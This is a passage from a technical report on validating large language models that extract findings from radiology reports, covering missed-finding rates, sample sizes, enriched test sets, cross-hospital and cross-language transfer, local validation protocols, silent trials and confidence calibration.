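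If two careful readers disagree on a quarter of the reports, a model that differs from the reference standard may have made a mistake or may have chosen the other reasonable reading, and it's impossible to tell which from the score alone.

### The Basel oncology study

*Data Extraction From Oncology Imaging Reports by Large Language Models* (Passweg, Schwenke and colleagues, 2026) is one of the more careful comparisons of models and people. It comes from University Hospital Basel, which also supplied the head scans discussed earlier. The researchers used 400 German CT, MRI and PET-CT reports on cancer patients, 100 to refine the prompts and 300 for the test. They registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to choose a flattering analysis afterwards.

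Medical students and doctors coded each report twice, independently, and a senior oncologist resolved any disagreements. The researchers then tested five open-weight models on the hospital's own computers: GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 32B, QwQ 32B and Mistral Small 24B.

The two main tasks were to record whether each relevant part of the body had metastases and to classify how the cancer had responded to treatment. For each task, the researchers tested whether a model was non-inferior to the human coders, meaning that its accuracy was less than five percentage points below theirs, after allowing for chance. A secondary task was to identify the original cancer.

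| Task | Agreement between coders | Kappa | Human accuracy | GPT-OSS-120B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metastasis sites | 96.6% | 0.77 | 98.4% | 97.6% |
| Original cancer | 91.5% | 0.90 | 95.2% | 94.0% |
| Treatment response | 76.2% | 0.68 | 86.0% | 78.3% |

All five models were non-inferior to the coders on metastasis sites, but none met that standard on treatment response. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate model on both. On treatment response it scored 7.7 points below the coders (90% confidence interval 3.8 to 11.6), so it was probably worse than they were, though the true gap may be smaller than the five-point margin.

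The human scores need careful interpretation because the coders helped write the answer key. When both gave the same answer, the study counted both as right. When they disagreed about a metastasis site, the oncologist's decision made one right and the other wrong. Human accuracy on metastasis sites must therefore be halfway between the coders' agreement rate and 100%. Their agreement rate was 96.6%, which gives an accuracy of 98.3%, almost exactly the published score. The small difference arises because the agreement rate covers all 400 reports. For treatment response, the same calculation gives 88.1%, slightly above the published 86.0%, probably in part because the oncologist could reject both answers.

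So the human score largely reflects how often the two coders agreed. A mistake they both made never lowers their score, but it could lower the score of a model that got the answer right. Passweg and colleagues acknowledge this bias and suggest using more than two coders, which would make shared mistakes less likely but cost more.

Two senior oncologists reviewed the items on which GPT-OSS-120B differed from the reference standard, without knowing which answer was the model's. They upheld the reference answer in 48 of 64 cases for metastasis sites and 50 of 64 for treatment response. With the corrections, GPT-OSS-120B was non-inferior on treatment response as well. However, the oncologists did not review items on which the model and the reference standard agreed. Correcting only the disagreements can raise the model's score but not lower it, so the revised result probably overstates the model's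 performance.

### One metastasis in four

The metastasis result is less impressive once omissions are counted. The 300 test reports produced 2,634 answers about particular sites, of which 193 were "present" and 2,441 were "absent". Always answering "absent" would have been correct 92.7% of the time.

The published figures for GPT-OSS-120B include its precision, 90.6%, and its F1 score, 81.8%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, an average that stays low if either of them is low. Anyone who knows F1 and precision can work out the sensitivity:

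sensitivity = (F1 × precision) ÷ (2 × precision − F1) = (0.818 × 0.906) ÷ (1.812 − 0.818) ≈ 0.746

The model therefore found about 144 of the 193 metastasis sites and missed 49, or one in four. With 144 correct entries, a precision of 90.6% implies 15 false ones. The 49 missed sites and 15 false entries add up to 64 errors, the same as the number of disagreements the oncologists reviewed. These counts also reproduce the published accuracy and negative predictive value.

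Similar arithmetic works for the human coders and two of the other models. All counts in this table are calculated from published percentages, so they may be off by one or two.

| | Sites missed (of 193) | False entries | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average human coder | 17 (9%) | 27 | 98.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 49 (25%) | 15 | 97.6% |
| QwQ 32B | 30 (16%) | 38 | 97.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14 (7%) | 98 | 95.7% |

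The human coders missed about one site in twelve. Llama 3.3 missed only about one in fourteen, but it had the lowest accuracy of the five models because it made 98 false entries. With so many "absent" sites in the data, even a modest tendency to mark sites "present" produces many such errors.

Errors by both people and models clustered in the lungs and lymph nodes, where radiologists often use ambiguous language. GPT-OSS-120B tended to record doubtful findings there as "absent", while Llama 3.3 tended to record them as "present". Part of the difference between the models may therefore come from different thresholds for recording a finding as present, which a better prompt might change.

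The 25% miss rate for GPT-OSS-120B is an estimate. Allowing for chance alone, the model's sensitivity could be anywhere from roughly 68% to 80%, and the range is slightly wider because some reports contributed several sites. The oncologists' review also overturned 16 of the 64 disagreements. Depending on how many of these were apparent omissions, the corrected miss rate is between 19% and 23%, or about one site in five.

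A model that misses so many metastases could still count as non-inferior because, with so few positive items, the five-point margin allows many omissions. A model that missed two-thirds of the sites and made no false entries would have been about 95% accurate, and would almost certainly have passed. Passweg and colleagues describe the margin as a "pragmatic feasibility threshold" for deciding whether the models deserved further development, and say explicitly that it is not a strict clinical safety limit. A hospital that cites the study as proof that the models are as safe as people is misreading it.

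When the researchers reduced the treatment-response question to whether the cancer had progressed, the models missed few progressions, but only 70.0% to 77.5% of the progressions they recorded were correct, compared with 96.6% for people. Mistral Small had the lowest accuracy on the full treatment-response task, 65.9%, yet its F1 score and precision imply that it found at least 98% of the progressions. Its output would be poor data for a clinical trial, but it might be a decent first filter for someone who will check every progression it records.

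The gap between accuracy and sensitivity also appears when people do the extraction. In the Heidelberg study, eight radiologists copied information from templated reports on pulmonary embolism into menus of permitted values. They got 99.5% of the fields right, but their sensitivity was 91.8%.

The newest of the Basel models came out in August 2025, and Passweg and colleagues expect larger commercial models to be more accurate. A better model may well miss fewer metastases, but we can't tell whether it does from its accuracy alone.

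### How many findings a test needs

A model that misses no findings in a test may still have a true miss rate above zero. The fewer findings the test includes, the higher that rate could plausibly be.

If a model misses a share *p* of findings, its chance of finding all of *n* unrelated ones is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A model that misses 1% has about a 5% chance of a perfect score on 300 findings. Setting the chance at 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. When a model misses none of the *n* findings, 3/*n* is the upper end of a 95% confidence range for *p*.

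In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch (1995) urges surgeons to apply the rule of three to reports of operations without complications. He credits the rule to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley and says it works for samples larger than 30. If a model extracts all 30 findings in a test, its true miss rate could still be as high as 10%. If it extracts all 100, the rate could be as high as 3%. To claim a miss rate below 1%, a developer needs to test the model on at least 300 findings with no omissions.

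Small tests are almost useless for measuring how often a model misses findings. The aneurysm study had seven ruptures, which is too few for the shortcut. Under the full formula, a model that found all seven could still have a true miss rate as high as 35%.

The bound is a worst case. In *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, Quigley, Revie and Dawson propose 2/(5*n*) as a best estimate when nothing has gone wrong, which gives 0.13% after 300 successes. That figure is reasonable for comparing two products, but a safety claim should use the worst case. The statistical note *single event* uses a stricter, two-sided interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of error instead of 5% and raises the bound to about 3.7/*n*. A developer would then need about 370 findings to claim a miss rate below 1%.

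One omission makes it considerably harder to claim a miss rate below 1%. The rule of three no longer applies, but the same reasoning, done on a computer, shows that a developer needs about 475 findings if one was missed and about 630 if two were. Developers should fix the size of the test beforehand, since otherwise they can stop while the score is still perfect.

The findings also need to be reasonably independent. If 300 findings come from 60 patients with near-identical follow-up reports, a model that correctly extracts a finding from a patient's first report will probably extract it from the rest, so the test provides much less information than 300 independent findings would.

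If a rare finding appears in 2% of reports, a hospital needs about 15,000 consecutive reports to collect 300 examples. The Basel coders took an average of two minutes per report. At that rate, one reader would need 500 hours, and two independent readers would need a combined 1,000 hours, before adjudicating any disagreements.

Estimating sensitivity to within a few points, without trying to prove that it is nearly perfect, takes fewer reports. *A simple nomogram for sample size for estimating sensitivity and specificity* gives the standard formula, due to Buderer:

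reports needed = 1.96² × *S* × (1 − *S*) ÷ (*L*² × prevalence)

Here *S* is the expected sensitivity, *L* is the acceptable margin of error and 1.96 is the value for 95% confidence. For an expected sensitivity of 90% and a margin of error of five percentage points, the formula gives 138 positive reports. At 2% prevalence, getting that many requires a sample of about 6,900 reports.

A schema with many fields needs this calculation for each important finding. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel*, a study of a laboratory test for many respiratory infections, based its sample size on an average prevalence of 10%. The rarer infections might have had too few positive samples, so the study planned from the start to add stored and artificially prepared ones. A set of reports large enough to test extraction of pleural effusions may likewise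 contain hardly any ruptured aneurysms.

### Enriched samples and real prevalence

The usual solution, which the laboratory researchers also chose, is to add positive cases on purpose. In enriched sampling, a hospital looks for reports that probably contain the finding and mixes them with ordinary ones. It might collect 300 reports with a pulmonary embolism and 300 without, which is far less work than reading 15,000.

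The method used to find reports for the sample can bias the result. If staff choose reports in which the extraction model has already found an embolism, the sample will contain none that it missed, and sensitivity will appear to be 100%. A keyword search is better but favours plainly worded reports, which are the easiest for a model to process correctly. Sources outside the report avoid much of this problem. For example, pharmacy records could identify patients who started blood thinners soon after a scan, and operating lists could identify repaired aneurysms. Readers would still have to confirm that each report mentions the finding.

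Enriching a test set with reports that contain a finding leaves sensitivity unchanged if the added reports are typical, because sensitivity depends only on reports with the finding. But precision depends on how common the finding is. For example, a hypothetical model with 95% sensitivity that makes a false entry in 5% of reports without the finding would have 95% precision if half the reports contained the finding, but only about 16% if 1% did.

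| | Enriched test: 600 reports, half with the finding | Ordinary work: 10,000 reports, 2% with the finding |
|---|---|---|
| Found | 285 | 190 |
| Missed | 15 | 10 |
| False entries | 15 | 490 |
| Sensitivity | 95% | 95% |
| Precision | 95% | 28% |
| Negative predictive value | 95% | 99.9% |

Although 19 of every 20 alerts are correct in the test, nearly three-quarters are false in ordinary work, and staff may soon start to ignore them. The negative predictive value is higher in ordinary work than in the test, even though the model still misses one finding in 20.

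The general formula, with *S* for sensitivity, *F* for the share of negative reports that receive a false entry and *P* for the real prevalence, is:

precision = *S* × *P* ÷ (*S* × *P* + *F* × (1 − *P*))

For rare findings, precision depends heavily on *F*, so the test also needs many negative reports. If the hypothetical model had made no false entries in the 300 negative reports, *F* could still be as high as 1% by the rule of three, and precision in ordinary work could be as low as 66%.

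The effect is extreme for very rare conditions. *The First Positive* (2022) considers a test for a condition that affects one person in 250,000. If the test has no false positives, its precision is 100%. If it has one false positive per 13,000 people, precision falls to 4.9%. Reducing sensitivity from 100% to 90% then lowers precision only to 4.5%.

Negative reports should come from a random sample of the hospital's ordinary work, including difficult ones that mention an old embolism or say the radiologist could not exclude one, because a comparison group of entirely normal scans would make *F* look too low. The corrected figures apply only where sensitivity and *F* stay the same, and a hospital with different reports can't assume that they do.

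### Weighting errors by harm

Sensitivity and precision still give every omission the same weight. In the invented chest CT report from the previous section, omitting the lung nodule could delay a cancer diagnosis, while omitting the minor collapse at the lung bases would probably harm nobody. A long schema usually has many more fields for minor findings than for serious ones, so an average over all fields is a poor measure of dangerous errors.

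One remedy is to weight each type of error by its likely harm and add up the weighted counts. The Basel counts show how much this can change the choice of model. Here a false entry always has a weight of 1, and the weight of a missed metastasis site varies.

| Weight of an omission | GPT-OSS-120B | QwQ 32B | Llama 3.3 70B | Average human coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 68 | 112 | 43 |
| 3 | 162 | 128 | 140 | 76 |
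| 10 | 505 | 338 | 238 | 192 |

Lower totals are better. GPT-OSS-120B is the best of these three models if omissions and false entries are about equally bad. QwQ becomes the best once an omission is about 1.2 times as bad as a false entry, and Llama 3.3 once it is about 3.8 times as bad. The human coders have lower totals than the models at every weight shown, but they have an advantage because they helped set the reference standard.

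The right weight for an omission, relative to a false entry, depends on what the hospital will do with the record. For a registry, a false metastasis may distort the data about as much as a missing one, so a weight near 1 is sensible. For a follow-up worklist, a false entry might take a coordinator two minutes to check, while an omission might delay a patient's follow-up by months if no other channel catches it. Clinicians can estimate the weight by saying how many false entries they would be willing to check in order to catch one more real finding. If they say 20, the weight is about 20.

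Measurements need a different approach because the size of a numerical error is a poor guide to its harm. Recording a man's 5.7 cm aortic aneurysm as 5.3 cm puts him below the usual threshold for surgery. Recording a 3.9 cm aneurysm as 3.5 cm is an equally large error but would probably affect his treatment less. A test could count how often the extracted value puts a patient on the wrong side of a treatment threshold, and report this alongside the average error.

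All such weights are judgements, and someone who sets them after seeing the results can make almost any model score highest. Clinicians should agree on them before the test, and the published results should include the raw counts so that readers can apply their own weights. Even with sensible weights, good performance on hundreds of trivial fields can offset missed ruptures. For the few findings where an omission could kill someone, it is safer to require a minimum sensitivity for each and reject any model that falls short, whatever its total score.

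## Validation across report types, hospitals and languages

A model can extract nearly every finding from the reports used to test it and still do much worse on reports from another hospital, or on reports of a different type of scan at the same hospital. A hospital that adopts a model because of published results assumes that its own reports resemble those in the study.

### What differs between sets of reports

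Radiologists use different words for different scans. In a wrist X-ray report, they usually write "fracture", but in a spine MRI report, they may instead describe a vertebra that has lost height and has swollen marrow. Performance can therefore vary considerably by body region, and an overall score can hide this variation, both in extraction and in error checking. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, Qwen3 checked reports from a second hospital for errors. Its overall accuracy rounded to 100%, but its average F1 score was 97% for chest reports and only 84% for spine reports. The type of scan mattered less, with a balanced accuracy of 95% for X-rays and 92% for MRI.

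Fink and colleagues studied pulmonary embolism reports that all followed a single template, and they warn that performance may differ with other templates or free text.

Radiologists at the same hospital tend to write alike, even without a template. *Cardiac magnetic resonance imaging-large language model Meta AI* describes a model trained on heart scan reports from one campus and then tested on a separate set whose impressions were about a third shorter. The model scored slightly lower on most conditions in the separate set. Two of the 31 conditions never appeared in that set, so the model could not be tested on them.

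The drop was larger in *Open LLM-based actionable incidental finding extraction from [18F]fluorodeoxyglucose PET-CT radiology reports*, a study of unexpected findings that need follow-up. The F1 score for recognising reports with such a finding fell from 92.5% at the first hospital to 81.2% at a second, and the F1 score for picking out the right sentences fell from 74.5% to 52.4%. The researchers say that true performance was better than this at both hospitals, because the scoring penalised some correct answers when sentence boundaries or writing styles differed. That seems to explain the sentence scores better than the report scores, since at report level the model only had to decide whether there was a finding.

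Hospitals also differ in how often each finding occurs. *Comparative performance of large language models in structuring head CT radiology reports* (Takita, Walston and colleagues, 2025) tested three commercial models on 3,949 Japanese reports from emergency departments. Bleeding inside the skull appeared in 5.8%, 28.5% and 46.2% of the reports at the three institutions. Gemini 1.5 Pro had an overall sensitivity of 95% and a precision of 92%, which implies a false entry in about 2.3% of the reports without a bleed. If its sensitivity and false-entry rate were the same at every institution, precision would be about 97% where bleeds were most common and 72% where they were least common.

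Sensitivity may change too, because wording varies with the patient's stage of treatment. GPT-4o was 97% accurate in the same study but missed 12% of the bleeds, or about 100 of 856. Reports that described a bleed as unchanged were a common cause of omissions across the three models. Takita and colleagues included only each patient's first scan, so a neurosurgical ward, where many scans are follow-ups, would probably see more of these errors. Patients who have had skull surgery are another group to check separately, because descriptions of earlier surgery were the most common cause of false fracture entries.

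Some tasks transfer well. In *large scale evaluation of machine learning models in identifying*, GPT-4 identified follow-up recommendations with an F1 score of 96.9% on chest X-ray reports from an outside hospital and 97.3% on the researchers' own CT reports in a test of performance over time. This may be because radiologists tend to phrase recommendations in a few standard ways.

Researchers seldom test whether their results transfer. *Performance of large language models for extracting clinical data*, a systematic review of extraction from breast cancer pathology reports, found only one study with validation across institutions. Even the careful Basel oncology study by Passweg and colleagues covered a single centre.

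### One prompt at six American hospitals

A group led by Mana Moassefi at the Mayo Clinic ran the broadest test of a single prompt. Ridley explains in *LLMs perform well for annotating radiology reports* that the researchers developed the prompt at Mayo and sent it to all six sites inside a ready-made program. The other five sites, listed in Diagnostic Imaging's *Clinical Applications of LLMs in Radiology* (2025), were the University of California's San Francisco and Irvine campuses, Massachusetts General Brigham, the Moffitt Cancer Center and Emory University. Each site ran the model on its own computers and compared its answers with local investigators' labels, so nobody had to share patients' reports.

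The reports covered five diagnoses: liver metastases on abdominal CT, bleeding around the brain on head CT, pneumonia on chest X-ray, fractures of the neck on CT, and growth of a glioma (a brain tumour) on MRI. The six sites probably collected about 3,000 reports in total. Klenske, writing in the Radiological Society of North America's conference newspaper, says that each site collected 500, and the group's earlier conference abstract gives the same figure. The journal abstract, *Cross-Institutional Evaluation of Large Language Models for Radiology Diagnosis Extraction* (2025), could be read as meaning 500 reports across all six sites, 100 for each diagnosis.

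According to the journal abstract, the program let every site use one common model, and performance was consistent across sites and diagnoses. The earlier abstract, by Moassefi, Folio and colleagues, in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Multi-Institutional Radiology Report Annotation*, gives results for individual sites, which used several models. These are the main ones:

| Site | Model | Average accuracy | Range across the five diagnoses |
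|---|---|---|---|
| Mayo Clinic | Llama 3.1 70B | 93.6% | 89–96% |
| Massachusetts General | Llama 3.1 70B | 93.2% | 82–99% |
| San Francisco | Llama 3.1 70B | 91.0% | 78–99% |
| San Francisco | Llama 3 | 84.4% | 66–93% |
| Emory | Llama 3 70B | 65.7% | 41–90% |

The three sites that used Llama 3.1 70B had similar averages. Mayo had a second entry for the same model, which averaged 90.4%, so the three sites' averages differ by no more than Mayo's two results do.

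Emory is the exception, and its older model probably explains only part of the gap. In San Francisco, Llama 3 scored about seven points lower than Llama 3.1, but Emory's score was another 19 points lower. Diagnostic Imaging notes that Emory's reports were older and came from a larger group of radiologists, and that lower scores at a centre often reflect more variable report structure. Some of the errors may also have been failures to follow instructions. Moassefi and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if the model gave a long explanation instead of the requested short answer, even though most of these explanations were correct.

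Accuracy varied widely between diagnoses, which the averages don't show. Massachusetts General also tested a configuration labelled "simple", which averaged 91.2%, only two points below the main one. But accuracy on one diagnosis fell from 97% to 66%, while on another it rose from 82% to 97%. The abstract doesn't make clear which diagnoses these were. A small version of Llama 3.1 at Mayo scored 95% on one diagnosis and 4% on another. Random guessing would score far higher than 4%, so the problem was probably the format of the model's answers.

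Pneumonia was harder for the models than fractures or liver metastases. Klenske attributes this to ambiguity in the reports. A hazy patch on a chest X-ray may be infection, fluid or partly collapsed lung, and the radiologist often can't tell which without knowing whether the patient has a fever. Reports therefore contain phrases such as "may represent pneumonia", but the models had to answer yes or no. A more capable model won't necessarily do better, because the right answer depends on how the hospital defines "yes".

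These results are encouraging for research, the group's intended use, but they are weaker evidence for safety because the abstracts report only accuracy. Even if 50 of the 100 reports for a diagnosis were positive and a model identified all 50, its true miss rate at that site could still be as high as 6%.

### Japanese and Chinese reports

Reports in other languages can also contain terms with no equivalent in English, the language of most medical text used to train models. Dutch radiologists, for example, use "splinterinfarcten" for small, streak-like areas of dead tissue in the cerebellum. The Llama model in *Automatic Extraction of Structured Information from Brain MRI Reports* consistently mistranslated this term, which led to extraction errors.

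A small model trained for the language of the reports can sometimes compete with a large general one. Yamagishi, Nakamura and colleagues (2025), in *Development of a Large-Scale Dataset of Chest Computed Tomography Reports in Japanese*, trained a BERT model with about 110 million parameters to recognise 18 findings. They used 22,778 reports from Istanbul, which GPT-4o mini had translated into Japanese from an English version. On 150 further reports, whose translations radiologists had corrected, the small model had a higher F1 score than GPT-4o on 11 findings, an equal score on two and a lower score on five.

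The small model's lead over GPT-4o is less decisive than it sounds. Only two of the 11 differences were statistically significant, those for enlarged lymph nodes and partial lung collapse. GPT-4o also received a basic prompt without examples, while the small model had learned how the dataset was labelled from thousands of reports. All the reports were originally Turkish, and Yamagishi and colleagues acknowledge that their model may do worse on reports written by Japanese radiologists.

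The more useful result for validation is the small model's performance on two versions of the same 150 reports, the raw machine translation and the radiologists' corrected one. Its overall F1 score fell from 97.0% on the raw text to 95.2% on the corrected text, but the published percentages imply that missed cases of thickening around the airways rose from one to six out of 21. In one example, the radiologists had changed "peribronchial thickening" to "bronchial wall thickening", and the model no longer recognised it. False entries for consolidation rose from three to ten. Since the patients and findings were the same, the change in wording must have caused these errors.

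Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ran Score*, tested whether a prompt refined on reports in one language would also work in another. They refined the prompt for Qwen3-14B on 300 English chest X-ray reports from Boston, then applied it unchanged to 150 reports from a Chinese teaching hospital and its affiliated community hospitals. Six radiologists labelled both sets for 21 findings, and at least four had to agree on each label.

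The published comparison makes the transfer look almost perfect, with accuracy of at least 95% on 17 findings in English and 16 in Chinese. However, the English results in that comparison match the ones from before the researchers added their final examples to the prompt. With the final prompt, all 21 findings reached 95% in English, so the drop was larger:

| Finding | Accuracy on English reports, final prompt | Accuracy on Chinese reports |
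|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 100% | 99.3% |
| Pneumothorax | 100% | 97.3% |
| Pleural effusion | 99.3% | 96.0% |
| Lung lesion | 98.3% | 92.0% |
| Pneumonia | 99.0% | 89.3% |
| Lung opacity | 95.0% | 89.3% |

Language may not be the main reason. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their English scores are too high because they measured them on the same 300 reports they had used to refine the prompt. The hospitals and patients also differed. Lung opacity, for example, appeared in 22% of the Boston reports and 40% of the Chinese ones.

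The choice of model mattered more for the Chinese reports than for the English ones. With the earlier prompt, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 both scored about 94% on lung opacity in the English reports. In the Chinese reports, Qwen3 scored 89.3% and DeepSeek-R1 69.3%. The prompt may have worked better with Qwen3 because the researchers had fitted it to that model's mistakes. A lack of Chinese training text is unlikely to explain the gap, since both models come from Chinese companies.

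Two features of the test probably make all the models look better than they are. The researchers excluded uncertain findings, which removes much of what makes pneumonia difficult to extract. The test also used only 150 reports, which contain few examples of most findings; consolidation appeared in 4%, or about six. Even the 89.3% for pneumonia could plausibly be anywhere from 83% to 94%. The published range is narrower, but it appears to assume 300 reports.

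### A local validation protocol

Published results can help a hospital decide which models to try, but the hospital still has to test them on its own reports. It would need to do this, for example, before using a model to list patients over 50 with fractures so that its bone-health clinic can offer them osteoporosis treatment.

Validation should begin with a written statement of the intended use, including who will act on the list and whether patients missing from it will reach the clinic some other way. The use determines what counts as a finding. The clinic needs to know about old fractures, whereas an emergency alert probably shouldn't include them. Possible fractures also need a rule, because a model could do well under one rule and badly under another. Takita and colleagues counted a possible bleed as present, while Zhang and colleagues left uncertain findings out.

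Next, the hospital lists the types of report that might mention a fracture. Scan type and body region are the obvious divisions, but template, language and author can matter just as much. For example, if an outside company reports the night-time scans, its reports should be a separate type until the hospital has evidence that the model performs similarly on them and the rest.

The hospital then draws a sample of each report type, large enough to measure sensitivity for that type alone, and sets aside a few of the reports for developing the prompt. The developers don't read the rest until the test. All of a patient's reports should go into the same group, since follow-up reports often repeat earlier wording.

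Before anyone sees the results, clinicians set the lowest acceptable sensitivity for each critical field and a limit on false entries. They also need to decide whether the minimum applies to the measured sensitivity or to the lower end of its confidence interval. Using the lower end is safer, especially for small samples.

The team now freezes the model version, prompt, schema and surrounding software. This matters because the change to the "simple" configuration at Massachusetts General barely affected average performance but lowered performance on one diagnosis by 31 points.

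The hospital then runs the test and examines each report type separately. In this invented example, the clinicians have required the one-sided 95% lower limit for sensitivity to be at least 90%.

| Report type | Fractures in reports | Found | Sensitivity | Lower end of range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limb X-ray | 300 | 294 | 98% | 96% |
| Hip and pelvis X-ray | 80 | 77 | 96% | 91% |
| Spine CT | 80 | 76 | 95% | 89% |
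| Spine MRI | 40 | 26 | 65% | 51% |
| **All reports** | **500** | **473** | **95%** | **93%** |

The pooled result passes comfortably, even though the model missed more than a third of the 40 fractures in spine MRI reports. If it had missed all of them, pooled sensitivity would still have been 89%. Limb X-rays make up most of the total because they are common, and their reports are also the easiest to extract from. Spine fractures are often a sign of osteoporosis, so the model missed some of the patients the clinic most wants to find, and the pooled figure doesn't show this.

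Extraction passes for both types of X-ray report and fails for spine MRI reports. It may well be good enough for spine CT reports, but the hospital needs more of them to show it.

The developers could try to fix the MRI problem by adding typical wording to the prompt. In Zhang and colleagues' study, adding examples raised sensitivity for fractures from 50% to 100%, although this was measured on the same reports used to choose the examples. After any such change, the hospital needs fresh MRI reports for the next test, because the developers have seen the answers to the old ones. It also has to retest the other report types, in case the new prompt performs worse on them.

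### Running silently beside current practice

Even a good test uses reports that somebody has selected and prepared. Before relying on the system, the hospital should therefore run a silent trial, sometimes called shadow mode, in which the system processes live reports but nobody uses the output.

Many of the problems that come up in the trial have little to do with the language model. Some reports may never reach the software, or may arrive before the radiologist has added an important correction. A department may have changed its template since the developers collected the test reports. The trial also shows how long processing takes and how many false entries staff would have to deal with in a normal week.

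In the fracture example, a nurse might already compile the clinic's list by hand. Staff would compare it with the system's list and read the report for every patient who is on only one of them. If a patient is only on the nurse's list and the report describes a fracture, the system has made an omission. If a patient is only on the system's list, the entry may be false or the nurse may have missed the patient. Staff also have to read a random sample of the remaining reports to check for fractures that both the nurse and the system missed.

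The hospital must decide in advance what to do when the silent system finds something that current practice has missed. Withholding it from the patient's doctor would be indefensible, so a person should confirm the finding in the report and pass it on. For urgent findings, the comparison between the system's output and current practice has to happen the same day, because an audit at the end of the trial would be too late.

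The length of the trial should depend on the number of findings it collects. At 200 emergency head scans a week, a hospital where 5.8% of reports mention a bleed would need about nine weeks to collect 100 bleeds. A hospital where 46.2% of reports mention one would need just over a week.

After the trial, the hospital releases the system only for the types of report that passed. The software should block the others automatically, and clinic staff should know that they aren't covered, or they may assume that a patient with a spine MRI and no entry has no fracture. In the example, the nurse would continue to check spine MRI reports by hand. The trial results will also become outdated as reports and software change after release.

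### What studies should report

A hospital can learn more from other people's studies when researchers describe them fully. TRIPOD-LLM, a checklist that Gallifant and colleagues published in 2025, sets out what a study of a language model in healthcare should report. It has 19 main items and 50 sub-items, some of which apply only to particular types of study. Among other things, it asks researchers to report the model and version, how they developed the prompts, where the data came from and how people labelled the data. A study can meet every item even if its model misses half the findings, because the checklist is a standard for reporting.

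Casey and colleagues' review showed that extraction studies often omit the details a hospital needs most, including how people labelled the reports. The breast pathology review calls for several annotators and a formal measure of their agreement. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025), which covers hospitals in three countries, does state that one person labelled the reports for two of its tasks and two people labelled those for others.

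Results for each site are also often missing. *TRIAGE*, a framework for assessing medical AI, calls for them in addition to pooled averages. For extraction, the most useful addition would be a table with the number of positive reports and omissions for each finding, site and report type. It would take up little space, and readers could use it to calculate sensitivity for reports like their own.

### The cost for small hospitals

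A small hospital may reasonably object that it can't afford all this work. At the Basel coders' pace, two people labelling 1,000 reports would need about 67 hours in total. Computing is a smaller problem. The Dutch brain MRI system processed about 120 reports an hour on two high-end graphics processors, so it could process 1,000 in a little over eight hours on rented hardware. The hospital may also not have enough cases of rare findings. If strict validation is required, these tools may end up only in large teaching hospitals.

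Hospitals can share some of the validation work. A regional group could build one test set with hundreds of examples of each critical finding, including rare ones that no small hospital could collect alone. Where privacy rules prevent hospitals from pooling reports, they can share the program, run it locally and combine only the results, as the six American sites did.

A shared test set can't fully replace a local one. Its reports may be easier than the hospital's own, and if the set is public, a model may have seen it in training. It works best for ruling out weak models before local testing. A model that passes still needs a check on a smaller local sample, chosen to include the hospital's own templates and reporting habits. Small hospitals that use the same reporting company and templates could reasonably do that check together.

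A hospital can also validate one field on its most common type of report, release the system only for that use, and handle everything else as before. At the bone-health clinic, extracting findings from limb X-ray reports alone would still save the nurse a good deal of reading. If the hospital can't do even that much testing, it can still use the system to catch findings that its existing process misses, but not as the only way to identify them.

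## Confidence scores and error guarantees

Validation shows how often a system makes mistakes, but not which records contain them. If a model misses one fracture in 20, the bone-health clinic doesn't know which patients were missed. A confidence score for each extracted value might help, because staff could check the doubtful values against the reports and accept the rest. Some researchers use such scores to guarantee that no more than a chosen share of the accepted values will be wrong.

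The scores carry some information about false entries. They are much less useful for omissions, because most systems score only what they extract.

### Where the scores come from

A confidence score can come from the probability that the model gives to each possible next token, or piece of its answer. For the side of an effusion, probabilities of 97% for "right" and 2% for "left" indicate high confidence, whereas 52% and 46% indicate low confidence. When a hospital runs the model itself, its software can read these probabilities with almost no extra computation.

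Token probabilities are harder to interpret when a model reasons in writing before it answers. In *CeRTS*, Schimmelpfennig, Bhattarai and colleagues (2025) compare all the likely ways of completing a JSON field instead of looking only at the one the model wrote. On lung cancer discharge summaries, their method separated right from wrong answers better than the previous best method for all eight open models they tested. But it performed poorly with DeepSeek-R1, which they attribute to the model's reasoning steps. The reasoning probably already contains the answer, so the model copies it with near certainty, whether or not it is right.

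A simpler method is to ask the model how confident it is. This works with any model, but the stated confidence tends to be high. According to *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, models typically rate their confidence between 80 and 100, often in steps of five, and smaller models do so whether they are right or wrong. In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, which tested models on explaining reports to patients, models stated a confidence of at least 8 out of 10 for most of their safety-critical errors (61.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 93.8% for GPT-4o mini and 100% for Grok). These are older models doing a different task, so the figures may not apply to extraction with current models.

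The software can also run the same model several times with a little randomness, or run several models, and treat disagreement between the answers as a warning. This catches unstable answers but not shared mistakes, such as the three ruptures that all four models missed in the aneurysm study.

Finally, a second model can act as a judge, using the report to decide whether an extracted value is supported. This can catch false entries, but a judge that checks only extracted values cannot detect missing ones.

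### Calibration and discrimination

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of the values to which it gives 90% confidence, about 90% should be correct. Researchers usually summarize the mismatch as the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the values into groups by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. Here is an invented example with 100 extracted values:

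| Values in group | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 98% | 47 | 94% | 4 points |
| 30 | 90% | 24 | 80% | 10 points |
| 20 | 70% | 10 | 50% | 20 points |

ECE = (0.5 × 0.04) + (0.3 × 0.10) + (0.2 × 0.20) = 0.09

This model is overconfident in every group. ECE ignores the direction of the gap, though, so an underconfident model could have the same score.

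A low ECE does not make a score useful for finding errors. A model that gives every value 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time has an ECE of zero, but its scores can't be used to choose which values to check. To be useful for that, scores need to be lower for wrong values than for right ones. A common measure of this is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen wrong value has a lower confidence score than a randomly chosen right one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

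Many studies report neither confidence scores nor error guarantees. *Large language models in healthcare*, a scoping review, found that only a minority of studies reported calibration, and that models were often overconfident when they were wrong.

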